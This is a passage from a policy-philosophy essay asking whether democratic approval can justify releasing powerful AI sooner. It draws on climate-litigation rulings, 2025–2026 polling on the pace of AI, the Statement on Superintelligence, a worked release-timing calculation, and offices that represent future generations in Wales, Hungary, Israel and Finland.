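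The ruling is also less of a defeat for democracy than it might seem, because the judges were applying a limit that an earlier democratic majority had adopted. In 1994, German legislators amended the constitution to make the state responsible for protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations. The judges observed that elections encourage short-term thinking and that later generations have no voice in today's politics, which is why the legislators had adopted the limit.

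Within months, the legislature raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a 2040 target of 88% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the rules that made individual ministries responsible for missed targets. Elected politicians still had much choice about how to share the burden.

The carbon budget is a good analogy for AI if early development uses up options that later people will need, such as the ability to switch a system off. It is less helpful for a sudden catastrophe, since nobody can measure how much of its allowance for extinction risk a country has left.

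### The Swiss grandmothers

In a June 2021 referendum, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a stricter carbon law. By then KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 older women, had taken Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights because Swiss courts had refused to hear its case on its merits. The women argued that heatwaves were especially dangerous at their age and that the government was doing too little about climate change.

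The Swiss government warned that judges would be bypassing democratic debate. In April 2024 the court ruled, by 16 votes to 1, that Switzerland had violated the women's right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland had missed its own 2020 emissions target and had not worked out a national limit on its remaining emissions. The judges said that democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority of voters and their representatives, in disregard of the rule of law.

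This is probably the clearest judicial answer to the sovereign objection, but it protects only living people. The judges accepted that later generations will bear a growing burden and cannot take part in today's decisions, yet they held that a state's legal duties under the European Convention on Human Rights are owed to people alive now. They left Switzerland to choose its own measures and said that courts could not replace action by legislatures and governments.

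In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament passed declarations that the country was already doing enough, and in August the government broadly agreed. The European committee that checks whether countries comply was not satisfied, and in March 2025 it asked for more information. The majority could still resist the result in practice after losing the legal argument.

### The children who sued the United States

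*Juliana v. United States* began in Oregon in 2015. Twenty-one young people, aged 8 to 19, said that the federal government had encouraged fossil fuel use for decades while knowing the danger. They relied partly on the public trust doctrine, arguing that the government held the atmosphere in trust. The climate scientist James Hansen joined the case as guardian for "future generations".

In 2016 Judge Ann Aiken let the case go ahead. She thought the Constitution might protect a right to a climate that can sustain human life, and that the federal government could have duties as a public trustee. The government fought for years to prevent a trial.

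In 2020 a federal appeals court voted two to one to order her to dismiss the case. The majority accepted that climate change was harming some of the plaintiffs and that the government had contributed to it. But they reluctantly concluded that a court could not design and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels, and that the plaintiffs would have to persuade politicians or voters instead. The dissenting judge compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences while an asteroid approached.

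The plaintiffs asked for a narrower remedy, and Aiken let them continue. In May 2024 the appeals court again ordered her to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, so the case ended without a trial after almost ten years.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes American judges will protect later generations from risky AI policy. A plan for the pace of AI development would raise many of the same difficulties, since judges would have to weigh technical evidence, foreign competition and the interests of people waiting for new medicines. They might find it easier to block one unlawful release than to supervise a national policy.

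The appeals court in *Juliana* decided that it lacked the power to order the remedy. It did not hold that the government had a right to cause the harm, so the case does not establish that a majority may treat later generations as it likes. The decision left in place any duty officials already owed to those generations.

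## Weighing the approval given to faster AI

If a steward says that the public has approved faster AI, a judge would want to check whether that is true. The claim is doubtful in the United States, where the president has pushed for speed since January 2025 but most adults tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

### Six ways a public can approve

Approval means more if people know the facts, are answering a specific question, and can hear and argue with opponents first. The table lists six forms of approval in rough order of their authority to decide. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people picked by lot listen to experts for several days and then make recommendations.

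| Form of approval | What do people know? | How specific is it? | What can dissenters do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum on a particular plan | Whatever the campaigns taught them | Very | Campaign, then accept the result |
| Statute passed after debate | Legislators can call witnesses | Very | Propose amendments, and repeal it later |
| Election in which AI was one issue | Often little about AI | Hardly at all | Vote for someone else |
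| Executive action | Officials may know a lot, the public little | Often very | Sometimes nothing until afterwards |
| Citizens' assembly | A lot, if the experts disagree openly | As specific as the question | Argue in the room and record their dissent |
| Opinion poll | Usually little | Depends on the wording | Nothing, though pollsters count them |

A vague referendum ("Should our country lead the world in AI?") would count for less than a careful statute. The order also changes if the steward wants evidence of what people think once they know the facts. A citizens' assembly would then rank near the top, although it decides nothing. An election would rank near the bottom, since someone who voted for a candidate because of food prices may dislike that candidate's AI policy.

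Almost all of these approvals cover one country at most. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so even a unanimous American referendum would leave out nearly everyone a disaster could kill.

### The American government's policy on speed

Official American support for faster AI has come mainly from the president. In January 2025 Donald Trump signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text on Counsel Stack. The order also revoked earlier policies that he regarded as barriers to innovation. CIO Dive reported that in July his administration published a plan with more than 90 policy actions, and that he promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI.

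Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was more cautious. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Under the order, developers may let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that this must not be read as a mandatory licence. In the opening section of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credits America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

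The public had little part in this. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the resulting framework as effectively a licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework in October, so Americans can hardly have approved its terms, even though they elected the president who ordered it.

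A company that cited these policies as a reason to hurry would also be mistaking permission for an instruction. A government that declines to require licences leaves the company largely free to decide when to release a model.

### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The poll interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to a news story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and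 Sanders, 2026).

Other pollsters got similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents in a February survey said too quickly and 2% said too slowly, while 16% chose the "not sure" option. YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in early May. In January, Fox News asked registered voters a slightly different question, about the use of AI, and found that six in ten thought it was moving too quickly and 6% too slowly.

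Wording matters more when pollsters ask about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good and 55% chose harm. The positive share was nearly four times as large as in Pew's survey, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

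Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can produce badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did.

He also reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll with a more alarming question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "could potentially" covers very unlikely dangers, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely. The questions about pace are more useful to a steward.

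### The case that Americans want speed

The best polling evidence for acceleration is about national competition. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted for the RAND Corporation in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or higher, and the same proportion rated their concern about China leading at 6 or higher. Gallup also found in 2025 that Americans favoured their country's advancement in AI.

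But 78% of the RAND sample also rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems for safety at 6 or higher. Since 72% and 78% add up to 150%, at least half the sample must have given high scores to both. A politician could accurately quote either figure alone. Neither question measured how much extra danger people would accept to stay ahead of China, and an answer to that would be much closer to approval of acceleration.

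Americans don't seem to want AI development stopped altogether. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and to no regulation by 78% to 8%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules at all, the ban won by 63% to 17%. The 1,007 respondents came from opt-in panels, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, though the gaps are large.

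### Votes on data centres

In November 2026, some Americans voted on local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

These are real votes on specific proposals, so they rank high in the table, but the proposals concerned local construction. Support for local construction can depend heavily on household bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose one. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Someone who votes against a data centre may be happy for the company to build it in the next state, and voting for one does not mean accepting a risk of catastrophe.

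### Opinion in other countries

People elsewhere are often more positive about AI. In a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, shows more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

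By contrast, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that more people were concerned than excited about AI across the 25 countries surveyed. Pew chose different countries and asked a different question, so the surveys do not necessarily conflict. Ipsos also notes that people often feel both emotions.

None of this establishes support for acceleration. Gallup's question about trust, for example, was about whether AI gives accurate information. A shopkeeper in Jakarta who is happy with a translation app has not been asked whether a California laboratory should launch superintelligence two years early. Still, the international surveys give reason not to treat American worry as the opinion of humanity. If people in poorer countries expect more from AI, as they reasonably might, a slower pace chosen by Americans would also affect people who had no vote on it.

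### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some campaigners want to make public approval a condition of developing superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on development, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed it, according to the institute's website.

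At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute has an obvious interest in this result, but other pollsters have also found very few people who want AI developed faster.

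The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which counts everyone who was unsure or chose something in between as an opponent. By the same method, an AI company could claim that 36% of Americans had not asked for caution.

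Critics think the Statement's conditions are unworkable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes his exchange with the policy analyst Dean Ball, who doubted that existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule. Ball also thought that enforcing a ban would require a global body with dangerous powers. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, replied that people can agree on a principle before they agree on how to enforce it. Tegmark's example was child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before anyone had settled the definition of a child.

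The Statement requires scientists to agree that the system will be safe, so buy-in by living people is not enough. This condition mainly protects later generations. If superintelligence really is safe, people in 2150 have much less to complain about, whether or not the public approved it. Requiring public approval as well gives living people a veto, which can only make the steward more careful.

The scientific condition, though, doesn't address who should control the system. Scientists could agree that the controls work, but even a perfectly controllable system can leave Mira, the woman born in 2150, under rulers she cannot remove if those rulers control it. A living public that trusted the first people in charge might buy in as well, and both conditions would then be met without anyone having considered who would be in charge in 2150.

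How the public's approval is obtained also matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing colleagues say, "We need to sell the public on AGI". Persuasion is a normal part of politics, but a company that profits from approval and knows more than anyone about the risks is badly placed to be the public's main source of advice, much as the Younghusbands' bank was badly placed to advise them.

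It is also unclear which public the Statement means. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory argues for a global consensus because everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but only some will share the gains. A global consensus would be fairer to the living but nearly impossible to organise.

### Can anyone give informed consent to superintelligence?

A more radical objection is that no vote could count as consent. People can consent only to what they understand, and a system far more capable than its builders may act in ways they cannot predict. If the experts do not know what it would do, they cannot tell voters what a yes vote would approve. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory of the Statement, called superintelligence a power "we could neither understand nor control". If the objection is right, nobody could meet Haggstrom's requirement of informed consent from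 most of humanity.

One reply is that people can consent to a risk without knowing the odds, as the first volunteers to take a new drug do. Neither they nor the researchers know what the drug will do to them, but the volunteers know that it is an experiment and roughly how badly it might go. Similarly, officials could tell voters that experts put the chance of disaster anywhere from 1% to 30%, and that nobody knows how to narrow the range. Someone who then voted yes would be agreeing to a gamble with unknown odds, and adults are allowed to do that with their own lives.

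But drug researchers start with small doses and a few people, and a volunteer who feels ill can drop out. If the drug kills him, his neighbours are unharmed. A launch that could kill everyone has none of these safeguards, so the comparison works better for a gradual release that people can stop.

Another reply is that the objection would have ruled out almost every invention. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had public buy-in and a consensus that it was safe. Probably none had, and nobody in 1450 could have given informed consent to the printing press. This is a good reason to deny that a technology is wrong merely because nobody consented to it, but it gives little reason to think that people did consent. Printing also never had a serious chance of killing everybody.

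If slower AI development delays a treatment by ten years, the patients who die in the meantime did not consent to the delay. Every option, including doing nothing, imposes something on people who never agreed to it, so a lack of consent can't decide the matter by itself.

People can also consent to a way of making a decision when they cannot foresee the result. A patient may let a surgeon decide how much to remove once the surgeon can see the tumour. Voters could likewise authorise a regulator to examine each new AI system and stop any that looked too dangerous. Their approval of that process would be informed, but it would last only as long as the regulator did the job properly.

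The objection therefore fails in its strongest form, but a weaker version seems right. Approval covers only the risk that people heard about. If a company tells voters that the chance of disaster is about 1% when its own researchers think it is nearer 20%, a yes vote does not approve the additional risk.

### Approval as a release

Suppose the evidence changed completely. After a year of honest debate, 70% of a country's voters approve a specific plan to release advanced AI two years sooner than safety researchers advise. The government could try to use the result in four ways:

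- to release itself from its duties to later generations;
- to settle the claims of living people;
- as evidence of how much risk is reasonable;
- to choose between plans that all treat later generations acceptably.

The vote cannot release it from its duties to unborn beneficiaries, however large the majority, for the same reason that Sam could not sign away Tessa's £200,000.

Voters could still change what the government is free to do by changing the plan. They might approve the early release together with a large safety budget, a way to shut the system down, and a law against anyone controlling it permanently. People born later might then have little to object to. That would be because of the safeguards, which would protect later generations just as well if the government had adopted them without a vote.

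### Approval and the claims of the living

The vote matters much more for the living. Like Ruth after the restaurant failed, the 70% who approved can't reasonably complain that the government took the risk they voted for, provided they knew what it was.

The 30% who voted no did not consent, but they had a fair say, which in a democracy answers some complaints. A voter who opposed a tax and lost should normally still pay it. It is less clear that losing a vote obliges him to accept a serious chance of being killed so that other people can have new medicines sooner. Most democracies partly protect some things, such as a person's life, from majority decisions, and the 30% could fairly say that this protection should apply here.

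Many living people would have had no vote. More than a quarter of the world's population is under 18, and children would live with the results for longer than the voters would. People abroad would share the danger, so the government would still owe them an explanation that did not rely on its election results.

On the evidence from 2026, a steward can't claim even this limited benefit. 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast and 8% think too slowly, so there is no majority for acceleration whose consent could settle its own claims. The strongest argument for the government is that voters elected it, but Labow reports that only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI.

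### Approval as evidence of a reasonable risk

Deciding whether a risk is worth taking involves estimating how likely the disaster is and judging how much the benefits matter. Voters have no special knowledge of how likely the disaster is, but they know a great deal about how much the benefits matter to them. If people with incurable diseases overwhelmingly wanted faster AI, a steward who had assumed they were content to wait would learn something important about how much the benefits matter to them.

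Living people's support for faster AI is weaker evidence when the question concerns other people. They support it partly to get cures and higher incomes for themselves, so their support is weak evidence that the risk is fair to people who will get less of the benefit. Their support for caution may be stronger evidence. If the people who stand to gain first from speed still think the pace is too fast, it is hard to see why someone speaking for later generations would ask for more speed.

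Many Americans don't think speed is good for them, which weakens that argument. In a survey described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 17% expected AI to affect the country positively over the next decade and 42% expected it to do so negatively. Some of the 64% in the AP-NORC poll may be worried mainly about their jobs. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Later generations share the concern about control, but the loss of particular jobs in 2028 may hardly matter to them.

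A steward should therefore treat the polls as moderate evidence that the current pace is hard to justify. They are not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because the AI systems would be no safer if the public became enthusiastic.

### Approval as a choice between acceptable plans

Approval counts most where later generations have no reasonable objection to any of the options. Suppose independent reviewers find a new system safe enough to release, and the remaining question is whether hospitals, the public or the armed forces should have it first. If the reviewers are right that each plan is acceptable to people in 2150, the living may choose among them for any reason, including impatience.

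Stewards could learn from existing polls. In one, RAND researchers asked people whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", which suggests that many had not made up their minds. But among those who chose a kind of institution, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, even though most of the sample wanted America to lead. A government with several safe options could reasonably give that preference a lot of weight.

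This leaves the public to decide who owns the systems, who pays for them, who gets the profits, which jobs to protect and how much surveillance to allow. People disagree fiercely about these questions, and most of the answers can be changed later.

### Should votes settle everything?

A committed majoritarian would distrust this arrangement. Somebody has to decide which plans are acceptable to later generations, and whoever does so controls which options the public can choose from. If a board of experts removes every fast option before the public votes, the public has only the appearance of a choice. The majoritarian would think it more honest to put every option on the ballot and do whatever the majority wants.

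The worry about the menu is justified, and it is a good reason to let an elected legislature set the limit on risk, in public and with the power to revise it. But most polls measure whether people would like AI sooner, while legislators setting that limit have to judge whether the risk would be fair to people who will live with the result and cannot vote. A majority can get that judgement wrong. Someone who loves the idea of living to 200 could consistently want AI sooner and still think the risk unfair.

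Majoritarians who favour speed also have to decide whether they are appealing to public opinion or to elections. If they mean public opinion on the pace of AI, they should want companies to slow down. If they mean elections, they can correctly point out that Trump won in 2024 and that a poll has no legal force. But an election victory gives authority to the government, and the winner of the next election may take the opposite view. Victory gives no authority to an unelected company board, even though the law does not forbid the board to hurry.

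## Working through a decision to release AI sooner

Suppose a government owns a laboratory that has built a powerful AI system. It can release the system now or test it for another year first. Independent assessors put the chance of permanent catastrophe at 2% if the government releases the system now and 1% if it waits the year. They define permanent catastrophe as either everyone dying or a small group gaining permanent control of the world. Knowing both figures, 62% of voters in an advisory referendum choose release now and 38% choose to wait.

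Ministers could take the questions in this order:

1. What kind of steward is this? It is a government, so the trust rule does not bind it in law and everything below is argument by analogy. If a charity owned the laboratory, its directors would also have to show that early release served the charity's purpose.
2. Whom does it owe? It owes care to the living people it might kill. If the replies to Parfit's non-identity problem succeed, it also owes something to people born later, who might have to live under the small group.
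3. Whose claims does the vote release? If 28 million people voted, about 17.4 million accepted the risk and cannot fairly complain about it later. They are roughly 0.2% of the people alive today. The other 10.6 million voters had a fair say but did not agree.
4. Would a judge consent for the unborn? On these figures, no. Release now doubles their risk, and getting the benefits a year earlier means little to somebody born in 2150. The plan fails the benefit test, so the judge need not ask whether the risk is reasonable or what a hard bargainer would demand.
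5. Can the voters speak for them instead? No, because many voters want treatments they may not live to see if the government waits, while people born later would mainly inherit the extra risk.
6. Does the referendum override all this? It is advisory, so ministers may lawfully decline to follow it. Parliament could turn the result into a statute, which would change what ministers must do but would not supply anybody's missing consent.
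7. What is the vote still good for? It is evidence that most voters badly want the benefits soon. That is a reason to make the delay as short as the tests allow, and to release any part of the system that is already safe.

On these figures, ministers should wait, publish their reasons and let parliament overrule them if it disagrees.

The living might not gain from hurrying. About 62 million people die in a year. If every catastrophe killed everyone, an extra 1% chance of one would kill about 83 million people on average, so releasing AI a year early would do more harm than good overall, even if the system prevented every other death from its first day. A woman with six months to live would still be better off with early release, and ministers should admit that the delay harms her.

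### When waiting is the greater danger

As with the ten-year delay considered earlier, the result changes if the wait is itself dangerous enough. Let d be the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, causes a permanent catastrophe during that year. Suppose too that the system, if it works, ends all such dangers on the day of its release. Later generations then escape catastrophe with a probability of 0.98 if the release happens now, and (1 − d) × 0.99 if it happens in a year. Release now is better for them when

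(1 − d) × 0.99 < 0.98

This is true when d is more than about 1%. Waiting a year reduces the risk from AI by one percentage point, so it stops being worthwhile once the year adds more risk than that from other sources.

A 1% danger in a single year is about as extreme as the 11% over ten years in the earlier example. The threshold would be even higher if the system took months to have any effect, or if it made some of the other dangers worse, perhaps by helping amateurs design viruses.

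The most plausible way for d to reach 1% is through competition with a rival country. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another country will release its own system within the year, that this system carries a 5% risk of permanent catastrophe, and that releasing ours first would prevent it. Then d is 1.5%, and releasing now improves later generations' chances by about half a percentage point. Ministers who rely on this argument should explain where the 30% and the 5% came from. They should also ask whether they could persuade the rival to wait, since its ministers may be making the same calculation about them. Someone bargaining for later generations would still want more of the improvement than half a percentage point.

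### If ministers can undo the release

Suppose instead that ministers can fully reverse the release. The assessors' 2% estimate must then be wrong, because nobody can reverse a permanent catastrophe. If the assessors agree and cut both their estimates to nearly zero, later generations have little reason to object to either date, and ministers should follow the vote.

Most claims of reversibility are weaker than this. A government can switch off a system that runs only in its own data centres, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or a virus recipe that someone has already obtained. It may also be unwilling to switch off a system that its hospitals have come to depend on. Ministers could ask for a demonstration during a limited trial, with the system shut down for a weekend to see what stops working.

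### If nobody can tell the two risks apart

Suppose the assessors can give only ranges, 0.4% to 10% for immediate release and 0.2% to 5% for release in a year. The ranges overlap almost completely, so supporters of immediate release say that waiting has no proven benefit.

They may be misreading the numbers. Perhaps three assessors put the risk now at 0.4%, 2% and 10%, and the risk in a year at 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The assessors disagree widely about how dangerous the system is, but each thinks a year of testing would halve the danger, so their disagreement doesn't weaken the case for waiting.

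If every assessor thinks the extra year would change nothing, waiting only exposes later generations to other dangers, and the vote can decide the release date.

The decision is harder when the assessors don't know whether testing would help. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the system has a fatal flaw, and other dangers come to 0.1% over the year of waiting. For later generations, waiting is worthwhile if the tests have more than a 5% chance of finding and fixing the flaw. Uncertainty about the tests therefore favours release only if they are very unlikely to help or the year is unusually dangerous.

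### Substitutes for a judge

A judge can consent for Ann's possible third child, but no court can consent for people born in 2150. Ministers can adopt only parts of what a court provides.

| Substitute | What it copies from court approval | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An independent advocate for future people | Somebody argues for the absent side | A judge who must decide on the argument |
| A panel that can delay release | The power to send a plan back for improvement | The power to consent |
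| Published reasons addressed to later readers | A decision that others can check | Readers who can appeal in time |
| A share of the gains reserved for later generations | The better terms a judge might insist on | Any use if nobody is left to receive it |
| Release in stages | A limit on the risk, like the insurance in Clara's case | Protection if the first stage goes permanently wrong |

The advocate would need the assessors' data and money to hire her own experts. Without these, she could tell ministers only what they already know, that later generations would want everyone to be careful.

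A panel's power to delay needs a limit, because people die while it deliberates and an unlimited series of short delays would amount to a veto. The panel might be allowed to postpone the release for three months, and for three more if it names a test that the laboratory has not finished.

Publishing reasons takes little effort. The judge in the Sofer case wrote his for beneficiaries who were too young to read them or not yet born, and ministers could do the same. If they did so before the release, they would probably notice in time that "62% of us wanted it" is a weak reason.

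A reserved share of the gains would not compensate later people for every harm. In *Goulding v James*, the adults set aside 10% of the estate for children who might never be born, and a government could similarly put 10% of its AI revenue in a fund that no minister can touch for fifty years. The fund might fairly compensate later people for lost wages or polluted land, but not for either of the catastrophes here. In the first, nobody would be left to receive the money, and in the second, the people in control would take it.

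Releasing the system in stages would give the majority more of what it voted for. Suppose 50 hospitals start using the system now, at a 0.2% risk of permanent catastrophe, and the assessors learn as much from the trial as they would from a year in the laboratory. Full release then carries a 1% risk, so the total is about 1.2%, compared with 2% for releasing everything now. Later generations would still be slightly better off if everyone waited, so their advocate could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a longer trial. The plan also works only if the government is prepared to stop after the first stage.

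### The Welsh commissioner

Several countries have tried appointing someone to speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, appointed by the First Minister, since 2016. The commissioner advises public bodies on their duties under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (2015), which applies to 55 of them, according to the commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The Act allows ministers to dismiss a commissioner who is unfit, unable or unwilling to do the job, but it does not list disagreeing with ministers as a ground.

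The commissioner cannot make anyone obey. His strongest power is to review how well a public body is looking after the long term. The body must co-operate and respond to his recommendations, but it can reject them. Derek Walker, who holds the post until 2030, told members of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that this was "not a strong power". The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) counted only two such reviews, both by Walker's predecessor, though his office's *Section 20 Review* (2026) shows another this year. An accounting problem prevents him from carrying money over to pay for reviews. One professor told the committee that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

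The committee found that the Act had changed how some bodies plan, but that progress was mixed and too slow. Several organisations complained that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. The committee asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges, and letting the Senedd, rather than ministers, appoint and fund him.

His influence is also easy to undo. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled an M4 relief road near Newport because of its cost and environmental impact. In *A U-turn too far* (2026), the Liberal Democrat councillor Peter Black complains that Labour, which ran that government, now supports an amended version of the road. Emily Price's *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (2026) reports that Walker urged ministers on the morning of 6 October 2026 not to "take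 Wales backwards". That afternoon they announced an 18-month study of road improvements, according to Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (2026). Ministers have ruled out the original route, so Walker may still get much of what he wants.

In November, Walker called for Wales to stop approving new AI data centres until it has national guidance and safeguards (Stephen Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity soon backed him (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). The dispute is about the environmental effects of the buildings, not the risk of a permanent catastrophe. Walker can only ask for the pause.

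### Hungary, Israel and Finland

Hungary started with a stronger office. Its parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as commissioner for future generations in 2008, after three failed votes, and he soon had a staff of about 40. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, an article on his first annual report, describes his powers as "strong and very specific". In January 2012 a reorganisation merged Hungary's specialist commissioners into a single office, and the commissioner for future generations became a deputy with weaker powers. Fülöp resigned that year. Parliament still elects the deputy, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman* by the ombudsman's office (AJBH).

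Israel's office lasted for one term. From 2001 a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He could also delay a bill by asking for time to study it. Some members thought the office cost too much and interfered too much, and they appointed nobody to succeed him in 2006. Byskov and Hyams list it as "abandoned" in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*

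Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all sitting MPs. They respond to a report on the future that each government produces, and they study new technologies, but they seldom handle bills and cannot block them. The committee may have lasted because it does not compete with parliament. Walker wants the Senedd to have one too, according to Business News Wales' *People of Wales Must Help Shape Next Chapter of Future Generations Act* (2026).

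The two offices that could cause politicians the most trouble lost their powers within about five years, while the two that mostly advise have survived. Four cases don't prove much, and Hungary's government was centralising many institutions at the time. Still, an office for future people depends on living politicians for its money and existence, and they are most likely to resent it when it gets in their way. A government that wanted an advocate in the referendum case should appoint her and set her budget well before anyone knows which way she will argue.

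### Who could claim to speak for people in 2150?

Byskov and Hyams, two philosophers at the University of Warwick, suggest a test for choosing such people. Normally, someone who claims to represent a group needs the group's acceptance. Future generations cannot accept anybody, so Byskov and Hyams ask whether we could reasonably expect them to approve of the representative if they could. They compare this to a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient. The relative has to ask what the patient would have wanted, and may not choose whatever she likes.

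Anyone could claim to pass that test, so Byskov and Hyams add two others. The representative should have some experience of the kind of life that later people may face, and should sincerely want to help them. Since people can fake concern to get the job, they rely on psychological evidence that people who have been through something similar tend to feel more empathy. For climate policy, they conclude that the best representatives are people whom climate change is already harming.

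Their answer is hard to apply to AI. People who have lived under a dictatorship know something about what Mira might face in 2150, and survivors of an epidemic know something about engineered diseases, but nobody has experienced extinction. A worker who has lost her job to AI has relevant experience too, but she might reasonably prefer compensation now to safety research whose benefits come after her death. Byskov and Hyams consider a similar worry about climate victims and reply that helping people who are suffering now often helps later people too. That seems less likely here, since a retraining grant does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

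The test also authorises less than a steward might hope, because Byskov and Hyams separate choosing a representative from choosing a policy. Later generations should be able to accept their representative, but she must then reach a compromise with those who represent the living. So even if people in 2150 would have chosen her, we can't infer that they would have accepted the compromise she reached.

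Sceptics can go further and argue, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did, that imaginary acceptance adds nothing, because if a proposal is fair, its fairness is the reason to adopt it. Byskov and Hyams take no side on this. Dworkin's point is a useful warning in the referendum case, because a minister who says posterity would have agreed still has to explain why doubling its risk is fair.

A proxy can also attribute views to unborn people, who cannot object. The Welsh commissioner's annual report opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old from 2050, who tells readers, "Because of you, Cymru [Wales] is top of the world." The foreword is a harmless way to make officials think about people like her. But a laboratory could just as easily write one in which Ameerah thanks it for not waiting the extra year.

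The best argument for having a proxy anyway is that without one, usually nobody speaks for later people. Ministers will hear from patients, investors, the armed forces and 17.4 million voters. An advocate may misjudge what later people would want, but others can check her evidence and answer her objections, which they can't do if nobody raises them.

### Powers that fit a democracy

Jörg Tremmel, a German political theorist, has proposed a fourth branch of government to represent future generations. The existing three branches restrain one another, which helps to protect living minorities from living majorities, but none of them is responsible for protecting people who come later. A fourth branch would make that protection part of the constitution and harder to abolish than Israel's commissioner was.

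A separate branch need not have the final say. The political scientist Thomas Hale, interviewed in Farsight's *How the UN Plans to Govern for Generations to Come*, would give representative groups of citizens "proposal power". They would deliberate on long-term problems and send proposals to the legislature, where elected politicians would decide. He thinks this is not a big step for countries that already let juries decide guilt.

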